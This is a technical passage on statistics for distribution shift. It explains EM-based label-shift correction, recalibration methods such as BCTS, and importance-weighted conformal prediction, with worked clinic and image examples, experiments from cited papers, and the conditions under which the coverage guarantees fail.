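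When the clinic's test has become worse and the prevalence hasn't changed, EM raises the confidence in a positive result from 47% to 84%, although the true figure is 21%.

The clinic can't detect this mistake from positive and negative results alone. Those results give EM only one number to fit, the share of positives. EM can match any share between 10% and 80% exactly by adjusting the prevalence, whether or not the label-shift assumption is true.

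The clinic has something to check if the score has more than two values, for example if the laboratory also records whether each positive is weak or strong.

| Patients | Negative | Weak positive | Strong positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, source | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Healthy, source | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| New town, prevalence 40% | 62% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| New town, prevalence 10%, harmless infection causes weak positives | 62% | 30.2% | 7.8% |

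Under label shift, the share of weak positives must lie between 8% and 20% at every prevalence. If 30% of new patients have weak positives, something other than the prevalence has changed.

In *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) turn this idea into a goodness-of-fit test for a continuous score. They find the mixture of the two source score distributions that is closest to the target distribution and measure the gap between them. They then simulate data in which label shift holds and count how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one. Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues propose tests that assume label shift and check only whether the class frequencies have changed.

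The goodness-of-fit test can miss changes in the scores within a class. In simulations by Vaz and colleagues, it usually detected a change in the scores of the negative class, but not when those scores had moved so far that they matched the positive class, because a mixture of 100% positives then fits perfectly. The test can also miss a less extreme change. Suppose a third of healthy people in the new town carry an infection that produces the same mix of results as the disease. The clinic then observes 62%, 12.8% and 25.2%, exactly as if the prevalence were 40%, but a patient who tests positive has only a 21% chance of being ill. Doctors would discover this only by examining some of those who tested positive.

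### When the model was miscalibrated at the start

EM treats the model's outputs as the true source probabilities. Suppose a badly calibrated model doubles every patient's odds of illness. Its predicted chance of illness is 64% after a positive result, when the true figure is 47%, and 4.7% after a negative one, when the true figure is 2.4%. Its average output on source patients is 14.8%, although only 10% are ill. If the clinic enters 10% as the old prevalence, EM estimates a new prevalence of 25% even when nothing has changed. This raises the confidence after a positive result from 64% to 84%, while the true figure is still 47%.

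Temperature scaling can't fix this model. It can move 64% towards 50% but never below, and it has no way to make one class generally less probable. Alexandari and colleagues therefore proposed bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), which adds a constant for each class:

p(y | x) is proportional to exp(z_y ÷ T + b_y),

where z_y is the logit for class y. The practitioner chooses T and the constants b_y together, to make the labels of held-out source data as probable as possible. For the model above, T = 1 and a constant of −log 2 for illness restore the correct confidences.

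Averaging the model's predictions to get the source frequencies, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend, gives partial protection. The clinic would enter 14.8% instead of 10%. With no shift, EM would then leave the 64% unchanged, which is still wrong but no worse than before. In their experiments on retinal photographs, with temperature scaling only, EM cut accuracy by 64 to 92 percentage points when the source frequencies came from labels, but raised it by 1.6 to 2.7 points when they came from predictions. With BCTS, the gain was 3.6 to 4.7 points either way. The choice of source frequencies doesn't matter with BCTS because its best-fitting constants make the average prediction for each class equal that class's share of the labels in the data used for fitting.

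These experiments, now mainly of historical interest, changed the ranking of EM and the confusion-matrix methods, BBSE and RLLS. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated class weights, multiplied by 1,000. BBSE and RLLS use average probabilities here. Alexandari and colleagues drew extreme class frequencies at random for the CIFAR images and raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90% for the retinal photographs.

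| Data | Recalibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | BCTS | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 1,716 | 443 | 288 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature | 305 | 330 | 227 |
| CIFAR-100 | BCTS | 116 | 304 | 236 |
| Retinal photographs | None | 57 | 26 | 24 |
| Retinal photographs | Temperature | 53 | 22 | 21 |
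| Retinal photographs | BCTS | 10 | 14 | 22 |

EM is the worst method without recalibration and the best with BCTS, though not in every test. On CIFAR-100 with a mild shift and 10,000 images, EM with BCTS had an error of 88, compared with 73 for RLLS.

ECE, the usual calibration measure, would not have revealed the problem. On unshifted CIFAR-10 images, ECE was 1.00% with temperature scaling and 0.92% with BCTS, yet EM's error was about 30 times as large with temperature scaling. ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class, while EM uses the probabilities of all classes. Log loss was a better guide, at 0.292 with temperature scaling and 0.272 with BCTS.

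Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain these results. They prove that the error in EM's class weights has two parts. In simplified form, it is with high probability at most

(1 ÷ σ) × (A ÷ √m + C × calibration error on the source),

where m is the number of target inputs, A and C are constants, and σ is smaller when the classes are harder to tell apart. Quadrupling the target data halves the sampling part but leaves the calibration part as it was. A team with a million target inputs and a biased model will therefore get a precise estimate of the wrong frequencies.

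Calibration also matters more when the shift is larger. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source data, and a model is right 80% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. If one class grows to 70% of cases, EM estimates its share at 65%, and if it grows to 90%, EM estimates 80%.

Garg and colleagues also show why BBSE does worse. It counts predicted classes, which is a coarse form of calibration that discards the difference between a confidence of 0.6 and one of 0.99. When they gave EM the same coarse information, it did about as well as BBSE. With BCTS, EM's squared error was 2 to 10 times lower.

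EM performed much worse on text. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) used news stories with randomly chosen class frequencies to test Saerens and colleagues' finding that adjusted outputs were always more accurate than the originals when class frequencies changed. With two classes, EM reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by 43.5% on average for calibrated classifiers and increased it by 72.7% for uncalibrated ones. As the number of classes rose towards 37, EM often failed to converge and made the probabilities worse.

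This seems to conflict with EM's success on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A likely reason is that Esuli and colleagues had less labelled data. They trained and calibrated each classifier on 1,000 documents, or about 27 per class with 37 classes, while Alexandari and colleagues held out thousands of images for calibration alone. Esuli and colleagues also took the source frequencies from labels. The number of classes may therefore matter less than whether there are enough labels to calibrate all of them.

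### When the target data contain too little information

EM can make confidence worse when the sample is small, even if the model is perfect and the label shift assumption holds. Suppose nothing has changed at the clinic, so the model's original confidence is still correct, and the clinic runs EM on 20 new patients. In almost a third of samples this size, at most two patients test positive. EM then estimates that nobody is ill and lowers the chance of illness to zero, even for patients who tested positive.

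Collecting more patients reduces this error only up to a limit set by the source labels. Vaz and colleagues prove that no method's squared error can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the size of the smaller of the labelled and unlabelled samples. By their formula, if the clinic measured its test on 1,000 source patients, 100 of them ill, its estimate of the new prevalence would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, however many new patients it tested. The error grows as the scores of the two classes overlap more.

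A few target labels help here. Vaz and colleagues average the label-free estimate with the share of positives in a small labelled sample, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. With 100 unlabelled patients, the clinic's label-free estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Adding 30 randomly chosen patients whose condition doctors have checked would reduce the error to about 5.5 points.

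A longer window doesn't help if the frequencies drift within it. Suppose the prevalence is 10% in the first half of the window and 70% in the second. Across the whole window, 38% of patients test positive, and EM estimates a prevalence of 40%. It then gives every patient who tests positive an 84% chance of illness, when the right figures are 47% in the first half and 95% in the second. The correction has replaced a confidence that was right for half the window with one that is wrong in both halves.

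One remedy, from Vaz and colleagues, is to estimate the prevalence as a smooth function of time, using mainly cases from around each date. This takes more data and still assumes that each class's scores stay the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) instead uses a classifier's predictions to detect a change in class frequencies as cases arrive, so a team could start a new window after each alarm. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks whether a correction chosen in advance fits the incoming data. Its results are valid whenever the team looks, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift.

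### When a new class appears

Suppose the infection that mimics the disease is itself something the clinic should diagnose. It makes up 30% of new patients but none of the source patients, so its class weight is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The model also has no output for it. EM therefore has to divide these patients between "ill" and "healthy", and it greatly overestimates how common the original disease is. The proofs for EM and BBSE all exclude this case by requiring every target class to occur in the source.

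A similar problem arises when a model lists a class but gives it no probability. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options the user supplies. Depending on the data set, Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases. EM only multiplies probabilities, so it leaves these at zero.

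The goodness-of-fit test can reveal a new class if the classifier's scores for that class don't look like a mixture of its scores for the old classes. But a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so an unfamiliar input can still get ordinary-looking scores. Once a team suspects a new class, it needs to label some of the unusual cases and add the class to the model.

### What recent work changes

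Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to make the estimate less dependent on calibration. Their method, LEIP, counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities:

1. On held-out source data, find the recall of each class, meaning the share of its cases that the model classifies correctly. If the lowest recall is 80%, accept the model's predictions for the 80% of target cases with the highest confidence.
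2. Use the class frequencies among these predictions as the first estimate.
3. Go through the remaining cases from most to least confident. Apply the Bayes correction to each with the current estimate, add its most probable class to the count, and update the estimate.
4. Apply the correction to all the cases with the final estimate, and count the most probable classes again.

LEIP needs the correct class to have the highest probability after the correction, but the exact probability matters less. The table gives the mean squared error of the class weights, multiplied by 1,000, on CIFAR-10 under extreme shift, with 4,000 labelled images for calibration. Vector scaling is like BCTS but multiplies each class's logit by its own factor.

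| Recalibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 10.4 | 9.41 |
| Temperature | 2.70 | 6.04 | 5.39 |
| BCTS | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 |
| Vector scaling | 2.81 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

LEIP improves on EM in every row, but the choice of recalibration matters much more, and RLLS still does best without class constants. LEIP's advantage is clearer under mild shift, where with BCTS its error is 0.41, compared with 0.81 for EM.

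LEIP also depends on an accurate classifier. At the clinic, "healthy" is the more probable answer even after a positive test, so LEIP would start by classifying every patient as healthy and end with an estimated prevalence of zero. EM correctly estimates 40% from the same outputs.

Contrary to the advice to average predictions, Zhang and colleagues found that EM's error with temperature scaling fell from 6.04 to 2.48 when they took the source frequencies from labels instead. With BCTS, it stayed at 2.81. The conflict with the retinal experiments is unresolved, which is another reason to remove class-level bias first.

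Better class weights did not always improve decisions. Under extreme shift, the correction raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered average recall across classes, because the model predicted rare classes less often. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. A team that always picks the most probable class can miss rare, serious cases even when the corrected probabilities are right.

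Jev's training class frequencies are unknown, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average predictions as the source frequencies. Under simulated label shift on five text data sets, EM lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled source data lowered ECE much further.

### When to apply the correction

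Correcting is safer than leaving the model alone if all of the following hold:

- The team has a reason from outside the data to expect label shift, such as a known outbreak, and knows of no change in equipment, procedure or population that would alter what each class looks like.
- A score with many values passes the goodness-of-fit test.
- The team has recalibrated the model with class constants on enough labelled source data, and its average predictions match the class frequencies on source data that it did not use for fitting.
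- The confidence interval for the new frequencies excludes the old ones, and separate estimates from the earlier and later parts of the window agree.
- Every class that could occur in the target also occurs in the source.

The first condition matters most because the data can't fully test it. Suppose the clinic has narrowed the explanations to either label shift or a test that has become less accurate while prevalence stayed the same. For patients who test positive, correcting removes a 37-point error if the cause is label shift, but raises the error from 26 points to 63 if the test got worse. If the clinic measures squared error, as the Brier score does, it should correct only if it thinks label shift is at least 71% likely. Otherwise, it should keep the old confidences, treat them as unreliable, and have doctors examine about 20 of the patients who tested positive.

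## How do importance weights keep prediction sets valid when inputs change?

Class weights correct for changes in how common each class is. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes instead, and a conformal threshold set on the old mix can be too low.

Suppose 80% of the source images for the app that recognises animals are day images and 20% are night images, and the conformal threshold covers 96% of the day images and 66% of the night ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%. If night images rise to half the traffic, overall coverage falls to 81%, even though coverage on each kind of image is unchanged.

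*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses weighted conformal prediction to keep prediction sets valid when inputs change. This method counts each calibration score in proportion to its importance weight, which is how many times as likely its input is under the target distribution as under the source.

### The method step by step

1. Compute the nonconformity scores of the calibration examples, as in split conformal prediction.
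2. Give each score the importance weight of its input, w(x).
3. For a new input, add one more score, equal to infinity, and give it the new input's own weight.
4. Sort the scores and add up their weights from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight.
5. Put into the set every candidate whose score is at most the threshold. If the running total gets there only at infinity, the set contains every candidate.

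If all the weights are equal, this method is ordinary split conformal prediction. It is also close to the method for label shift, but under label shift the new case's weight depends on its unknown class. Here the weight depends on the input, which the team knows, so the same threshold applies to every candidate answer for that input. Inputs with different weights can have different thresholds.

The infinite score matters most in small samples. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration points and a 90% target. Without the infinite score, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, and coverage is 9 in 11, or 82%. Including it raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and coverage to 10 in 11, or 91%. The difference becomes negligible in large samples, as long as the weights do not vary too much.

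### An example with day and night images

Suppose the app has ten calibration images. Each image's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the app gives to the true animal, so a score of 0.1 means a probability of 90% and a score of 1.5 means 22%. Eight of the images were taken by day and have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. The other two were taken at night and have scores of 1.2 and 1.5.

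Night images then go from 20% to 50% of traffic. Assume that only the mix has changed, and that each type of image looks the same as before. A night image has an importance weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and a day image has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. The running total of the weights is 5 after the eight day images, 7.5 after the night image that scored 1.2, and 10 after the one that scored 1.5. The new image adds its own weight at a score of infinity.

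| New image | Total weight | 80% of total | Threshold at 80% | 90% of total | Threshold at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without weighting | 11 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Day, weighted | 10.625 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 9.56 | 1.5 |
| Night, weighted | 12.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 11.25 | Infinite |

At the 80% level, weighting raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.5. The set for a new image then contains every animal with a probability of at least 22%, instead of at least 30%.

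At the 90% level, the threshold for a day image is still 1.5, but a night image gets a set with every animal the app can identify. The night image's own weight is 2.5 out of a total of 12.5, or 20%, and all of it is placed at an infinite score. The ten finite scores hold the other 80%, which is less than the required 90%. With 25 calibration images in the same proportions, the night image's share would be 9%, and the threshold would be finite.

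The set with every animal is useless but honest. Two night images are too few to show which scores night images rarely exceed.

### Why the weights restore coverage

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain conformal methods with a "bag" of data. Here, the bag would hold the new image and the ten calibration images, each with its true label, in shuffled order. We could see all eleven images and labels but not which image is the new one.

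If the data are exchangeable, each image has a 1 in 11 chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chances are unequal. If image i is the new one, its input came from the target and the other ten came from the source. With p_s and p_t for probabilities in the source and target, the probability of this arrangement is proportional to

p_t(xᵢ) × [product of p_s(xⱼ) over the other images] × [product of p(yⱼ | xⱼ) over all images].

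Since p_t(xᵢ) = w(xᵢ) × p_s(xᵢ), this equals

w(xᵢ) × [product of p_s(xⱼ) p(yⱼ | xⱼ) over all images].

The bracket is the same whichever image is the new one, so the chance that image i is the new one is its weight divided by the total weight of the bag. This step requires covariate shift, because the labels cancel only if p(y | x) is the same in source and target.

If the new image is a night image, the bag contains eight day images and three night images, with a total weight of 12.5. Each night image has a 20% chance of being the new one, and each day image has a 5% chance. The new image's score is a random draw from the eleven scores with these probabilities, so by the definition of a weighted quantile, it has at least an 80% chance of being at or below their weighted 80% quantile. This is true for every possible bag, so it is also true on average.

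The new image's score is unknown until its label arrives, so the method replaces it with infinity. Tibshirani and colleagues show that this does not change the prediction set. If a candidate label's score is above the threshold, raising it to infinity does not change the threshold, so the candidate stays out. If the score is at or below the threshold, raising it cannot lower the threshold, so the candidate stays in.

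The property behind this argument is weighted exchangeability. Data are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where each z is an input with its label, and g does not depend on the order of the cases. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight function equals 1. For covariate shift, the weight function is 1 for the calibration cases and w(x) for the new case. Tibshirani and colleagues prove the coverage guarantee for all weighted exchangeable data, even if the cases depend on one another. In general, however, finding each case's share of the weight means summing over all possible orderings, which is impractical for more than a few cases. Under covariate shift, the sum reduces to the simple shares above.

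### What the guarantee requires and promises

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The shift is a pure covariate shift.
- Every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If the source had no night images, the weight of a night image would involve dividing by zero, and no reweighting of day images could show how the app performs at night.
- The team knows the importance weights, at least up to a common factor.
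- The calibration cases and the new case are independent draws, and the team did not use the calibration cases to train the model.

Under these assumptions, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size and any model, however inaccurate. For ordinary conformal prediction without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. This upper limit doesn't hold with weights, because a single case may hold a large share of the total weight. Coverage can then far exceed the target, as it does when every night image gets a set with all the animals.

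Like the ordinary guarantee, this one holds on average over inputs, and only for the target mix that the weights describe. If night images later rise to 70% of traffic, the team needs new weights.

Separate thresholds for day and night would avoid this problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a method with the right coverage at every input keeps that coverage under any covariate shift. But a separate night threshold needs at least four night calibration images at the 80% level and nine at the 90% level, and the app has two. A continuous input, such as temperature, has infinitely many possible values, too many to calibrate each one separately. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that an interval with guaranteed coverage at every value of such an input, whatever the data distribution, must have infinite expected length.

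Finally, as with ordinary split conformal prediction, a particular calibration sample may give a threshold that is too low. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, measured how often this happens in simulations with 2,000 calibration points, a 95% coverage target and exactly known weights. Under three strengths of shift, the threshold was too low for 48% to 50% of calibration samples. The figure was 53% with no shift, so weighting isn't the cause. To get adequate coverage from at least 95% of calibration samples, a team can set a higher coverage target. In these simulations, one way of doing so made the intervals 11% to 20% wider.

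### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make the threshold less precise, because a few heavily weighted scores largely determine it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

For the app, the weights add up to 10 and their squares add up to 8 × 0.39 + 2 × 6.25 = 15.6. The effective sample size is 10² ÷ 15.6 = 6.4, about a third less than the actual 10 images. With 1,000 calibration images in the same proportions, the effective sample size would be 640.

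A simpler way to match the target is to keep both night images and a random quarter of the day images. This method, known as rejection sampling, leaves about four images with the right mix. Weighting uses all ten, so its threshold does not depend on which images are randomly kept.

In Pournaderi's strongest simulated shift, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 660 for the 2,000 calibration points. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration samples was just under 1 percentage point, compared with 0.5 points without a shift. Having a third as much data should raise it from 0.5 to about 0.87 points, so the smaller effective sample size explains most of the increase.

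The rest arises because the effective sample size doesn't take the scores into account, so it is accurate only when weights and scores are unrelated. In Pournaderi's calculations for a 90% target, three shifts had the same effective sample size, 44% of the calibration set. The variance of coverage was 0.206 ÷ n when the weights were unrelated to the scores, 0.246 ÷ n when large scores had the large weights, and 0.114 ÷ n when small scores had the large weights. The app resembles the second case, because its night images have both the largest weights and the largest scores, so its 6.4 is somewhat optimistic.

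### Estimating the weights with a classifier

A team rarely knows the importance weights, so it has to estimate them from source and target inputs. For day and night images, it could count how many of each appear in the source and target sets. For inputs with many features, the common method is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as the WATCH monitor does. This requires no target labels.

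1. Collect source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and mark each with where it came from.
2. Train a classifier on these marks, so that it outputs a probability p(x) that input x came from the target.
3. Use the odds, p(x) ÷ (1 − p(x)), as the weight of x.

By Bayes' rule, if p(x) is correct,

p(x) ÷ (1 − p(x)) = (number of target inputs ÷ number of source inputs) × w(x).

The odds are therefore the true weight times a constant that depends only on how many source and target inputs the team collected. Suppose it has 1,000 source images, 200 of them night images, and 500 target images, 250 of them night images. The odds that a night image came from the target are 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25, and the odds for a day image are 250 ÷ 800 = 0.3125. Both are half the true weights of 2.5 and 0.625.

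Scaling every weight by the same factor doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on each score's share of the total weight. For example, halving every weight, including the new input's, leaves the shares and the effective sample size unchanged.

The probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, where an output of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and 0.99 gives 99. This second classifier therefore also needs to be well calibrated, which the team can check because the team knows which inputs came from the target.

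With estimated weights, the exact guarantee no longer holds, and coverage depends on how good the estimates are. But estimation can occasionally help. Suppose that by chance three of the ten calibration images are night images instead of two. The true weights then give night images 63% of the calibration weight, although they make up half of the target. A classifier trained on those ten images would weight night images based on their 30% share of the sample, at 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 each, which restores their share of the weight to exactly half. Pournaderi proves that estimated weights can make coverage less variable than the true weights do, if the ratio has a simple parametric form and the calibration inputs help to fit it.

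Other methods avoid the classifier. One uses kernel density estimation to estimate the source and target densities separately, then divides one by the other. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly. It caps every weight and makes the weighted average of many features of the calibration inputs match their average in the target. The paper's limit on the coverage error adds a term for the remaining mismatch between the inputs to a term proportional to 1 ÷ √(effective sample size). A close match is therefore not enough if a few examples hold most of the weight. The numerical guarantee is weak, because the second term alone is 25 percentage points with an effective sample size of 640 and 95% confidence.

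### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils, which are wing cross-sections. Each measurement has five input features, including the frequency of the sound and the speed of the air. The researchers repeated the following trial 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%:

1. Fit a linear regression to a random quarter of the data.
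2. Use another quarter, about 375 measurements, for calibration. The score is the distance between the predicted and the measured noise.
3. Test the intervals on the remaining half, where there is no shift.
4. Create a shifted test set by resampling from that half, drawing each case with a probability proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁). This favours low values of x₁, the logarithm of the frequency, and high values of x₅, which describes the layer of slowed air along the wing.

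The exponential in step 4 is also the true importance weight, up to a constant, so the researchers could compare true and estimated weights.

| Intervals | Test set | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights from logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights from a random forest | Shifted | 91.0% |

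The shift lowered the unweighted intervals' coverage by 8 percentage points, and all three sets of weights restored it. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without. To find out why, the researchers ran unweighted conformal prediction on the unshifted test set, reducing the number of calibration points in each trial to the effective sample size. Coverage varied by almost the same amount as it had with weights, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

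The weighted intervals were longer than the unweighted ones from this smaller calibration sample. The researchers had fitted the regression to source data without adjusting it for the shift. Weighting can widen the intervals to allow for a model's errors on target data, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

The random forest, a more flexible classifier than logistic regression, gave some inputs (about 2%) a probability of 1 of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers therefore kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals still varied more in length, and were sometimes much longer. Weighting did little harm on test data with no shift. Weights from logistic regression hardly changed the results, and those from the random forest made coverage slightly more variable.

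The experiment was an easy case. The researchers made the shift by resampling, so the relation between inputs and noise could not change, and every target input came from the range that the source covers. Neither condition is guaranteed in a real deployment. The shift also had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, in which the log odds are a linear function of the inputs. The random forest did equally well on average without assuming this form, but it had only five features to learn from, and the shift acted directly on just two of them. The 5,000 trials also reuse the same 1,503 measurements, so they give precise averages for this data set but don't show how well the method works on others.

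Even five features can be too many for some estimators. In a simulated shift of the same form, with 1,000 source and 1,000 target inputs, Pournaderi compared estimated weights with true weights that averaged 1. The average error was 0.12 for logistic regression and 0.69 for kernel density estimation. The largest kernel density weight was 36, while the true maximum was 4. The kernel density weights would have moved coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points, because most of their errors happened to be unrelated to the scores. A team without target labels could not have confirmed this.

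Because a photograph has thousands of pixel values, a classifier may separate source photographs from target ones almost perfectly. Its odds, which determine the weights, are then very large for some inputs and close to zero for others. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), weighted conformal prediction can "fail dramatically" when the weights have no upper limit or the team has to learn them from data.

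## When do importance-weighted prediction sets lose their coverage?

Weighted prediction sets can lose coverage if the weights are wrong, the source data lacks some kinds of input found in the target data, or the label probabilities for a given input change. Even without these problems, the one threshold a team deploys may be too low.

### Coverage lost to wrong weights

Suppose night images now make up 50% of the animal app's traffic, but the team's estimated weights imply 40%. The resulting threshold covers 98% of day images and 78% of night images. Coverage would be 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 78% = 90%, as intended, if night images made up 40% of traffic, but it is 88% on the real mix.

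Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, limit this loss with a short argument.

1. Wrong weights are the right weights for some other target. To find it, multiply the source frequency of each input by its estimated weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the app, this implied target has 40% night images.
2. If the team fitted the weights on data separate from the calibration set, weighted conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − α on the implied target.
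3. Now hold the calibration sample fixed. Whether the prediction set contains the true answer then depends only on the new case. Moving from the implied target to the true one changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between them.
4. Averaging over calibration samples gives

coverage on the true target ≥ 1 − α − (distance between the true and implied targets).

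Under covariate shift, this distance is half the average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)| over source inputs, where w is the true weight and ŵ is the estimated weight, scaled to average 1. For the app, the distance is 10 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only 80% coverage.

The app loses 2 points rather than 10 because the threshold still covers most night images. The loss is the 10-point error in the mix times the 20-point difference in coverage between day and night. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves a bound with this product form. If a threshold covers every kind of input equally well, wrong weights do not reduce coverage. A nonconformity score that adjusts for each input's difficulty can therefore protect coverage even when the weights are poor.

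Mittal and Gupta tested learned weights on 192 recorded movements of a robot arm, using a fixed model that predicts the camera's next view. They resampled the recordings so that small movements were common in the source and large ones in the target. Under the strongest shift, 90% prediction sets covered 55.0% of target cases without weights and 90.9% with learned ones. This was an easy case because the classifier that supplied the weights received the one feature that determined the shift.

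### Why the loss can be large and hard to check

With many features, small errors in the weights add up. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift changes only their means. A team estimates each change from 1,000 source and 1,000 target inputs, with a typical error of 0.045. With one feature, the target distribution implied by the weights is about 2 percentage points from the true one in total variation distance. The gap grows to about 18 points with 100 features and 52 with 1,000, even though the team has assumed the right form of shift.

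Coverage may not fall that much, because many of these errors may be unrelated to the scores. In Pournaderi's five-feature simulation, the target implied by logistic regression weights was 2 to 6 points from the true one, but coverage changed by at most half a point at any threshold.

The performance of the classifier that separates source from target inputs gives some evidence of how large the weight errors are. Mittal and Gupta prove that if the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each, the average weight error is at most √(2r) ÷ γ, where r is how far the classifier's log loss exceeds the lowest possible and γ is the closest its probabilities may come to 0 or 1. In the robot experiment, γ was 0.05 and r was under 0.0001, yet under the strongest shift the bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage. Outside such an experiment, a team doesn't know the lowest possible log loss, so it needs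 a further assumption to calculate r.

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that any method with guaranteed coverage in finite samples must usually return sets of infinite size, unless the team already knows either the shift or the distribution of labels given inputs.

A construction by Mittal and Gupta suggests how importance-weighted prediction sets can lose coverage. It divides the range of an input into very thin stripes, and target data are more common in every second stripe. If the stripes are much thinner than the gaps between sampled inputs, no classifier can find the pattern. Coverage can then fall if the stripes with more target data contain the hard cases. A threshold that covers all the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones has 90% coverage when the two are equally common, but only 82% when nine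 in ten cases are hard. Real data rarely look like this, but ruling it out requires assuming that the weights vary smoothly or have some other simple form.

Weights can look ordinary and still be wrong. Lou and Luo resampled Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, to make images with uncertain predictions more common. They estimated the weights from the model's class probabilities, with and without summaries such as the entropy of those probabilities. Their method allows coverage to fall short in 5% of trials. It fell short in 6.5% with the summaries and 28.0% without them. The weights estimated without the summaries were too close to equal, so the effective sample size was still about 80% of the calibration set and didn't reveal the problem.

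### Inputs the source never produced

Suppose 15% of an app's target images come from thermal cameras, and the source data has none. Every reweighting of the source data gives thermal images a probability of zero, so the reweighted distribution differs from the true target by at least 15 percentage points in total variation distance. If coverage is 90% on the other images and zero on the thermal ones, it is 76.5% overall.

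Weighted conformal prediction has a partial safeguard against losing coverage, because it places the new input's own weight at an infinite score. At the 90% level, the prediction set includes every candidate label if the input's weight is more than one ninth of the total calibration weight. If a classifier gives an image a probability of nearly 1 of coming from the target distribution, the image's weight should be that large.

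Capping the classifier's probabilities can disable this safeguard. With a cap of 0.99 and equal numbers of source and target inputs, no weight can exceed 99. If the app has 500 calibration images with an average weight of 1, a thermal image at the maximum weight accounts for 99 ÷ 599 = 17% of the total weight, so its set contains every animal. With 1,000 calibration images, it accounts for 9% and gets a normal-looking set, which is misleading because the source still has no thermal images.

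A safer approach is to reject inputs unlike anything in the source data before predicting. Lou and Luo show that their bound still holds for the accepted inputs, as long as the rejection rule uses the inputs but not their scores or labels. The team can then claim coverage only for accepted inputs.

### When label probabilities also change

Suppose the weights are correct, and the threshold covers 97% of day images and 83% of night images, or 90% overall. Foxes then replace many of the local dogs. The two look alike in the dark, so the distribution of photographs and the weights stay the same, but more of the night images show foxes. If coverage on night images falls to 63%, overall coverage falls to 80%.

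The bound by Lou and Luo allows for this with a separate term. With high probability, the miss rate of the deployed threshold is at most

α + (weight error × variation in miss rate across inputs) + (change in label probabilities) + (sampling error).

Unlabelled target data cannot show how large the third term is, however much of it there is. Pournaderi proposes a test that uses a small labelled sample from the target to compare the distribution of target scores with the weighted distribution of source scores. The two should match if the weights are right and the label probabilities have not changed. With 100 labelled cases and a much larger calibration set, the cumulative distributions must differ by about 14 percentage points at some score for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

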